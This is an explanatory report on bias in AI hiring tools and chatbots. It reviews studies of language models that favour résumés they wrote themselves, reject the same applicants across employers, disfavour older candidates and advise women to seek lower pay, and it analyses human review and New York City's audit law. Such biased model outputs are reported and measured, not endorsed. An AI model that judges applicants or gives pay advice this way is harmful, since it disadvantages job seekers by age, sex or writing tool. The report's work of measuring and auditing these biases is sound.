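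Word counts and tone are crude measures of quality, so the researchers also asked people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written ones. Only three people judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each, but this is better evidence than the regression because it doesn't depend on choosing the right controls.

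Most of this effect may not be self-preference, because the bias was much smaller when the researchers compared summaries by two different models. With controls, DeepSeek favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama's by 15.5%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's writing to its own. Measured against human judgements, none of these preferences was statistically significant. An applicant probably loses more by not using a chatbot than by using a different one from the employer's.

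To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with the model's. The model then chose four of the ten versions for interview. It was 23% to 60% more likely to choose the versions with its own summaries, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If "more likely" refers to the ratio of the two success rates, a 60% advantage means those versions took about 2.5 of the four places on average.

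The advantage would probably be smaller in real hiring. The candidates in the simulation competed against copies of themselves, so only the writing differed. In the main experiment, the models saw only the summaries and had no job description. A real screener also reads qualifications, which vary far more between applicants. When the models polished the human summary instead of replacing it, the preference was generally weaker, though it still exceeded 90 points for some models before controls.

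The researchers tested two remedies on the three models.

| Bias towards the model's own summary | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore whether a person or AI wrote the résumé | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The majority vote looks better, but much of its success could come from adding noise. Suppose the two small models chose at random. Half the time they would disagree, leaving the decision to GPT-4o, and the other half they would agree, so their random choice would decide the vote. That alone would cut the bias from GPT-4o's 82% to 41%, but it would also halve GPT-4o's advantage over chance in picking the better candidate. The small models in the vote had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and even the larger Llama 3.1 8B picked the better candidate only 66% of the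 time in Castleman and colleagues' hardest test. An employer should check that the panel can still pick good candidates before adopting this remedy.

Xu and colleagues finished their paper in August 2025, about 15 months after GPT-4o came out and nine months after Llama 3.3 70B. New York City's required audits cover race, ethnicity and sex, so they don't directly test for bias toward applicants who used a chatbot. An outcome audit could detect this bias if one group used chatbots more, but the difference would probably be too small to flag. Suppose a screener advances 36% of applicants who used a chatbot and 24% of those who didn't. If 60% of men and 40% of women used one, the selection rates are 31.2% for men and 28.8% for women. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule.

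A preference for machine-written text can also distort an audit, because auditors often have a model write their test résumés. Castleman and colleagues used both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write theirs, partly because of this risk.

### When many employers reject the same person

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere. That helps less if the next employer's screener makes the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five employers, and every employer rejects half of them:

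| How the employers decide | Applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|
| Independently | 31 |
| Partly on a shared score | 119 |
| With the same screener and the same requirements | 500 |

In the first row, the chance of five rejections is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. In the second, half the applicants have a low shared score. Each employer follows that score half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, so it rejects low scorers with a probability of 0.75 and high scorers with a probability of 0.25. The share whom all five reject is then

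(0.75⁵ + 0.25⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.119

Each employer rejects 500 people in all three cases, so an audit of any one employer can't tell them apart.

Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee that employers' decisions will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If employers all upgrade to the most accurate models, their mistakes may become more alike.

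The researchers then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In their simulated job market, every employer had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. That share was slightly higher when employers used only the latest model from each company.

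The 20% figure includes people who were a poor fit for the job, whom good recruiters would also have rejected. Kim and colleagues tried to separate shared errors from shared good judgement by subtracting a human rating from each model's rating and comparing the differences. These were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies. However, both differences used the same human rating, so an error in that rating would make the two models appear to share an error. The true correlation between their errors could be lower.

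Kim and colleagues also found a possible benefit for applicants. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, and employers moved down their lists when someone took another offer. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more on average, because those at the top of the lists had several offers to choose from. But this average leaves out the applicants who got no job, who are most at risk from repeated rejection.

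Applying more widely also helped less when employers shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when decisions were random, but only about twice as likely with one shared model.

### Four million real applications

Simulations may exaggerate the problem, since real employers advertise different jobs and applicants choose where to apply. The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed applicants through online games rather than with a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The software recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position, and employers were unlikely to consider the others.

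Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If it had rejected 41.8% of applicants to each position independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rate and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

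One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could have had the same results used in every application during that time. Some employers also shared the same model, though few applicants applied to two of them.

When the researchers had 495 of the vendor's models score 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, people had to apply 25 times to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

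Bommasani and colleagues argue that this clustering is distinctive to algorithmic hiring, because rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applicants were close to independent across employers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters would probably reject some of the same people too. The pymetrics data are good evidence that rejections cluster, but they don't show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

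The records also show that pooled results can hide a problem that race audits are meant to find. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

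This study appeared more than seven years after the first applications in its data. Existing audit duties would not have produced it sooner, because they require comparing groups of applicants screened by a tool, not following individuals from one employer to the next. Employers couldn't have produced it either, since each sees only its own rejections, but the vendor had the records all along.

### Age and disability

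Repeated rejection matters more if the models also share a prejudice. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for this in ten open models, each from a different developer. They gave each model a job advert and two synthetic candidates, and asked which to interview. They then varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, gender and age. The older candidates appeared to be 45 to 58, and the younger ones 22 to 35.

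All ten post-trained models chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Bone and colleagues also tested each model as it was before post-training. Post-training made eight of the ten less favourable to older candidates, and the average change was 3.6 points. It also made the models better at matching skills and experience to the job, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

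A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. If each model had chosen by independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, but the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and only 14.5% of younger ones.

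The study changed only the graduation year, so a 55-year-old could have the same listed career as a 25-year-old, and a model might have reacted to the short record rather than to age itself. It also described candidates with lists of traits, not full résumés. Still, the effect went in the same direction in all ten models, and many real applicants have short records for their age because they changed careers or raised children.

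Bone and colleagues published their results in September 2026, up to 20 months after the models came out. New York's audits don't cover age, even though age discrimination is central to the lawsuit against Workday. Adding age might not be enough to flag the gap that Bone and colleagues found. In their experiment, 79.9% of older candidates and 85.5% of younger ones avoided exclusion, a ratio of 0.93, which is above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule.

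There is less evidence on disability, though *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* found an overall penalty for disabled candidates. New York's audits don't cover disability either, and it would be harder to add to an outcome audit because many applicants don't disclose it.

### Chatbots that give pay advice

Job seekers can get biased advice from a chatbot even if no employer uses AI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay and earnings in January and February 2026. Many users only wanted to convert an hourly wage into a salary, but 18.5% of the messages were about a specific role and another 11% were about a role at a particular company.

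*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* appeared in autumn 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch. It compared prompts from the employee's side of a negotiation with prompts from the employer's. The median recommendations for the two sides differed by $7,500 with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and by $20,000 with a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. These results show how much an update can change a chatbot's pay advice, although neither figure measures discrimination.

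*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, June 2025) tested the salary advice that four models gave people who stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The researchers asked each model what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The models generally suggested lower salaries for women than for men, and lower ones for refugees than for expatriates. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

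Few people would describe themselves like that when asking about pay, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already know these facts. The models showed almost no bias when the researchers gave them the same identities and tested them on general knowledge, so a developer relying on that kind of test would have missed the problem.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests to four models about candidates who differed only in their names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, Llama slightly favoured women and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gender gap, but both recommended higher salary targets for men in this study.

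The models also gave men and women different priorities. When Born and colleagues asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate, they ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men. These differences closely matched what 500 American adults associated with caregivers and breadwinners.

The candidates had said nothing about their families or preferences, so a developer could not justify the advice just by replying that women value flexibility more on average, even if that is true. The reply is also a poor defence of the salary gap. A model that predicts a woman will earn less may be right about the labour market, but that prediction doesn't answer her question about what salary to aim for.

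The financial harm is harder to establish because Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice. In their earlier experiment, with 6,000 requests that stated the candidate's gender, the average gap was $2,408. If a woman's starting salary were lower by that full amount and she got 3% annual raises, she would earn about $27,600 less over ten years. The real loss would probably be smaller, since some users ignore the advice and employers don't simply pay what people request.

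The results appeared in October 2026, seven months after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. New York's law applies to tools that employers use to assess candidates, so it doesn't cover chatbots that advise candidates. Users can't easily detect the problem, because a woman who gets a reasonable-sounding figure doesn't see what the chatbot would have told a man.

OpenAI is in a better position to check. For its report, it sorted a sample of users by the gender associated with their first names, but only to compare what they asked. To test the answers, it compared GPT-5.4's figures for national average wages with official statistics and found that 99.8% were within 10%. The test prompt named an occupation and asked for an official source but contained no information about the user, so the test could not have detected the gaps that Born and colleagues found.

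## What happens when recruiters review the model's recommendations

Human review protects applicants from a biased screening tool only if the reviewer notices bad recommendations and overrules them, without adding a bias of her own. Employers often answer worries about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision, and lawmakers have relied on the same idea. New York City's audit law exempts some tools because a human decides, and Colorado's lawmakers provided a right to human review.

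### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test how well such review works, they recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and got usable data from 528. Each person completed four screening exercises, with four minutes for each to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview.

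Two of the five candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention. Half of the 16 jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, paid about $30,000 to $35,000 a year, and the other half, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, paid $110,000 to $135,000.

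Participants did the first exercise without advice. In the others, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderately biased recommendations on the preferences of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested in 2024, either copying or reversing them. The severely biased recommendations included both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other.

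The table shows the estimated share of exercises in which people chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

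The headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) misreads this result. The participants were not recruiters, and 90% is the share who chose mostly white candidates, which about half would have done without any advice. To estimate how often people followed the advice, suppose a share *f* always follow it and the rest choose mostly white candidates with probability *p*. For the high-paid jobs,

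f + (1 − f)p = 0.904 and (1 − f)p = 0.093

Subtracting gives *f* = 0.81, so people followed the severe recommendations about 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, they chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time, the same rate as people with no advice. For the low-paid jobs, *f* is about 0.71.

The figures also give impact ratios. Participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, two of whom were white, so a mostly white choice included both white candidates and one non-white candidate. If 75% of choices are mostly white, white candidates have a selection rate of 87.5% and non-white candidates 62.5%, a ratio of 0.71. At 90%, the ratio is 0.58. It could not fall below 0.5, because every choice included at least one non-white candidate.

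Even the moderate bias was large by the standards of recent chat models. When the researchers matched it to the embedding models' bias, about 74% of the recommendations for high-paid jobs favoured white candidates. The largest racial gap among Gao and colleagues' fourteen models was 3 percentage points, in favour of Black names. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but a recruiter who follows a slightly biased model will do much less damage than these participants did.

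The experiment may also make human reviewers look better than they are. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the exercises, and the researchers dropped those results, but an employer can't drop its recruiters' careless decisions.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to reduce the effect. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs about 13% more than those who took it afterwards. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so this is weak support for bias training.

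Doubting the advice did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. They may have resisted only the bias they recognised. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

### Professionals who knew the model discriminated

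In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two prediction models, neither a language model. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" model used neither attribute. The researchers told participants who received advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

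The HR professionals were equally likely to follow either model, so the warning and their experience did not stop the generic model's discrimination. They had some reason to follow the generic model, because they earned more if the person they hired had done well on an earlier arithmetic task. In the researchers' tests, it predicted performance with 91% accuracy, against 85% for the fair model.

The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and they overrode the fair model to suit those preferences. An auditor who examined only the model would have correctly found that it gave nationality no weight, but missed the discrimination in the final choices.

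The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, but they largely ignored the advice, according to the European Commission (2024), whose researchers led the study. That is hard to reconcile with the 81% in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks were different. The professionals stated their own preferences first and then compared two short profiles at a time, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé. An auditor can't apply either study's follow rate to an employer whose recruiters work differently.

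### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Human review did help in a study of recruiters doing their normal work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact an average of 23 people per job. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip.

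The researchers compared how often qualified men and women were selected. Lists recruiters built by hand were fairer than the software's recommendations, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves. An audit of the software alone would have overstated the gender imbalance among the people Jobindex contacted.

The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which gave them less opportunity to favor men or women than recruiters who see names. The company doesn't know who was hired. The comparison appeared in March 2026, nearly three years after the recommendations came into use.

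Results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more, which suggests that employers who adopt a screener to save time may lose some of the benefit of review. Better software could increase that loss. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because high-quality AI made them less attentive.

### Interviews by a voice AI

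The strongest field evidence that automation can help applicants comes from an experiment in which the AI gave recruiters no recommendations. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment, run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly assigned 67,056 applications: 40,103 to an interview by a voice AI, 13,557 to a human interviewer, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

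The voice AI used a language model and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every group, human recruiters reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and then decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |
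| Reported gender discrimination (survey respondents only) | 3.30% | 5.98% |

For every 10,000 applications, AI interviews led to about 100 more offers and 80 more people still in the job a month later. The recruiters don't seem to have lowered their standards, since 60% of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview lasted a month, compared with 57% after a human one. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

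The AI interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 in the recruiters' interviews, which may have given recruiters more information. But the AI's interviews were also judged by a recruiter who had not taken part, whereas recruiters who conducted an interview judged it themselves. A company might get some of the same benefit by having one recruiter interview and another decide, but the experiment did not test that.

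The result on discrimination is much less certain than the result on offers. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey. The percentages come from 62 reports of discrimination among 1,880 respondents after AI interviews and 22 among 368 after human ones. (The paper gives the totals as 1,818 and 346, which appear to be the numbers who answered no.) With three fewer reports in the human group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Applicants were also reporting how they felt they had been treated, which can't show whether equally good men and women got offers at the same rate.

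When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a person. In the group assigned to the AI, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and 7% had technical failures. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

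Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the study ended. He and Henkel had registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results. PSG had begun piloting the interviews only weeks before the experiment, so the first public results appeared about half a year after the tool came into use, a short audit delay for a finished product.

### When the software judges better than the recruiter

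Human review can make a decision worse if the software was right. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later.

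The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced how they scored the rest. Letting them overrule the AI might have made the shortlist less diverse and less accurate. But the recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the study can't show how they would have used them. The study also measured success by candidates' careers at any employer, not by their performance in the advertised job.

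Asking applicants to record answers alone, as the automated process did, cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recording, and an audit of the scores would not include anyone who dropped out.

### From a biased score to a biased hire

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to the insurance company. The screener recommends 300 of the men and 240 of the women, an impact ratio of 0.80. The recruiter follows its recommendation for 80% of applicants, chosen without regard to sex, and decides the rest from the résumé alone. If *f* is the share of recommendations she follows, then

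final gap = f × screener's gap + (1 − f) × recruiter's own gap

The screener's gap is 6 percentage points. The result depends on what the recruiter does with the other 20%:

| When she ignores the screener, she advances | Men advanced | Women advanced | Final gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% of men and 27% of women | 294 | 246 | 4.8 points | 0.84 |
| 32% of men and 22% of women | 304 | 236 | 6.8 points | 0.78 |
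| 22% of men and 32% of women | 284 | 256 | 2.8 points | 0.90 |

An audit of the screener alone would give 0.80 for every row, which overstates the harm in the first and third rows and understates it in the second. Even the unbiased recruiter in the first row removes only a fifth of the screener's gap.

The recruiter can't do even that if she sees only the people the screener recommended. If she picks half of them without regard to sex, she advances 150 men and 120 women, and the ratio stays at 0.80. To advance 150 of each, she would have to pick 62.5% of the women and 50% of the men. Picking them at different rates because of their sex would be disparate treatment.

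A recruiter can also introduce bias even when the screener is fair. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the screener recommends 270 of each, and the recruiter accepts all of them. She then reinstates 10% of the rejected men but only 4% of the rejected women. The final count is 343 men and 299 women, a gap of 4.4 percentage points in selection rates that an audit of the screener would miss.

These gaps are harder to detect among the people hired. If the company hires one in ten of the people in the table's first row, it hires about 29 men and 25 women. The ratio barely changes, but an outcome audit of the hires alone couldn't distinguish the gap from chance.

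### What employers have not measured

The existing studies each cover part of the path from recommendation to hire:

| Study | Who decided | What the AI did | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Recommended candidates (simulated) | Choices in an exercise |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Recommended candidates | Choices in a paid exercise |
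| Kaya and Bogers | Working recruiters | Recommended candidates | Who was contacted |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Working recruiters | Conducted interviews | Offers, job starts and retention |
| Avery and colleagues | Recruiters and AI, separately | Scored interviews | Jobs a year later |

None of these studies follows a language model's recommendations through working recruiters' decisions to hires and breaks down the results by group. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews held before human ones, reports how many candidates passed the human interviews and how many listed new jobs on LinkedIn five months later, but not how long they stayed or how well they worked.

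Employers could fill part of this gap from their own records if their systems keep the screener's recommendation alongside the recruiter's decision. In the example with the fair screener, an employer with records of about 280 rejected applicants of each sex would have an 80% chance of detecting that the recruiter reinstated men more often. The employer would also have to account for any differences in qualifications between the rejected men and women.

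Records of this kind can't show what the recruiter would have decided without the recommendation. To find out, the employer would have to hide the recommendation for a randomly chosen share of applications and compare recruiters' decisions with and without it.

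## New York City's bias audit law

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 5, 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. If every employer complied, every covered tool would be audited before it was used.

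The City Council passed the bill in November 2021. The law requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools but sets no passing score, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and still comply. Fortune (2021) had described a much stricter rule, which would ban hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they wouldn't discriminate by race or gender. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the agency that oversees the audits doesn't enforce those laws.

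### What an employer has to do

That agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), went through two drafts and two public hearings between September 2022 and January 2023 before settling the details, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

An employer starts by deciding whether the law covers its tool. The tool has to use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag or ranking. It also has to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count:

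- the employer relies on the output alone
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

The insurance company from the earlier examples might combine a screener's score with a skills test and a recruiter's rating. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if the same software's score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each. The law also covers automatic rejection below 70 points, because nothing else enters the decision. It probably doesn't cover a model that only writes summaries for recruiters, since a paragraph of prose doesn't seem to be a simplified output.

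The weight a company's policy gives the score may not match how much its recruiters rely on it, and that reliance varied widely between the studies in the previous section. An employer that has never measured that reliance can't know whether the law covers its screener, yet the law leaves that decision to the employer.

If the employer decides that its tool is covered, it hires an independent auditor. The auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool only scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group's scores that are above the median. The groups are based on sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of sex with race and ethnicity. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

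The employer has to post a summary of the results and the date it first used the tool on its website. It also has to tell candidates that it uses one. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, this notice must cover what the tool assesses, where its data come from, how long the employer keeps them and how to request another process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse this request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative.

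Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation fined at the top rate for a year would cost $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, job advert or applicant, so an employer that rejected 900 people with an unaudited screener could have committed one violation or 900. Rejected applicants can't sue under this law.

### Few employers published anything

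In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies that had published audit results (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Wright and colleagues then ran a much larger search, in which 155 students checked 391 employers' websites. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters' judgement counted for more than the software. An employer could have emailed its notices, posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look, or still been waiting for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was supposed to have one, null compliance.

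Some employers may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues argue that this could be rational. A low impact ratio on a company's website gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence they would otherwise struggle to get, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. The published audits therefore probably make the tools in use look less biased than they are.

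Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. That isn't a compliance rate either, since some of these companies may not hire in New York, and an applicant tracking system may not include a tool the law covers. But 2% is very low, given that nearly all of these companies use software to process applications.

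The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers could save a copy.

### What the published ratios show

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. Both results can be true because each report contains many ratios. The 13 reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each. If 4% of them were below 0.8, there were about 15 low ratios, or slightly more than one per report.

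A low ratio in half the audits is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it may seem, because small groups can have low ratios by chance. Suppose a tool selects 30% of every group in the long run, and one group has only 20 applicants. Its ratio falls below 0.8 if the tool selects four or fewer of them, which happens about 24% of the time. An audit that splits applicants by both race and sex can contain several groups of that size. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall, where the groups are usually large.

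Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined, and 23% of these sets of results contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the sets with such a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear trend in which groups did worse.

The ratios can also look better than they should. Under the law, auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 40% of a small group, 30% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63 if the auditor includes the small group when choosing the denominator, but 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 if she ignores it.

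### Applicants of unknown race

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants were missing it than had provided it. The auditor leaves applicants with missing information out of the ratios and only has to report how many there were.

Suppose 1,200 people apply to the insurance company. Of these, 600 say they are white, 200 say they are Black and 400 don't answer. The screener advances 180 of the white applicants and 50 of the Black applicants, so the selection rates are 30% and 25%. The published impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

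Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing answers could move such a result. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants didn't answer, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Both limits are calculated as if everyone who didn't answer belongs to the group. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. For the Black applicants, the limits are 50/600 = 8.3% and 450/600 = 75%. Dividing these by the white applicants' selection rate of 30% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.28 to 2.5.

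That range is too wide to be of much use to the company, and Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. But the company can narrow the range because it knows how many of the 400 the screener advanced. Suppose it advanced 60, or 15%, perhaps because people who skip optional questions also submit thinner applications. Suppose too that all 400 are either Black or white, and that the rate is 15% for both groups.

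| Black share of the 400 who didn't answer | Black selection rate | White selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 25.0% | 30.0% | 0.83 |
| 25%, the same as among those who answered | 21.7% | 25.0% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 18.3% | 30.0% | 0.61 |

The ratio drops below 0.8 once about 40% of the people who didn't answer are Black. That share is quite possible if Black applicants are more reluctant to state their race because they expect discrimination. The ratio can drop this far even if the screener treats Black and white non-responders the same, because Black applicants make up more of a group that does badly.

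Nobody could work this out from the published summary, because the law doesn't require the employer to report how many of the 400 advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding that figure.

Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants' demographic groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it still includes ratios that may not have been below 0.8.

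### Pooled employers, test data and the median

An audit on an employer's website may contain little or no data from that employer. The rules let an auditor combine data on applicants from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different jobs and using different cut-offs.

Suppose a retailer and the insurance company use the same screener. The retailer has 4,500 male and 4,500 female applicants and advances half of each. The insurance company has 500 of each and advances 30% of the men and 18% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.60. In the pooled audit, the rates are 2,400/5,000 = 48% for men and 2,340/5,000 = 46.8% for women. The insurance company can post the pooled ratio of 0.98.

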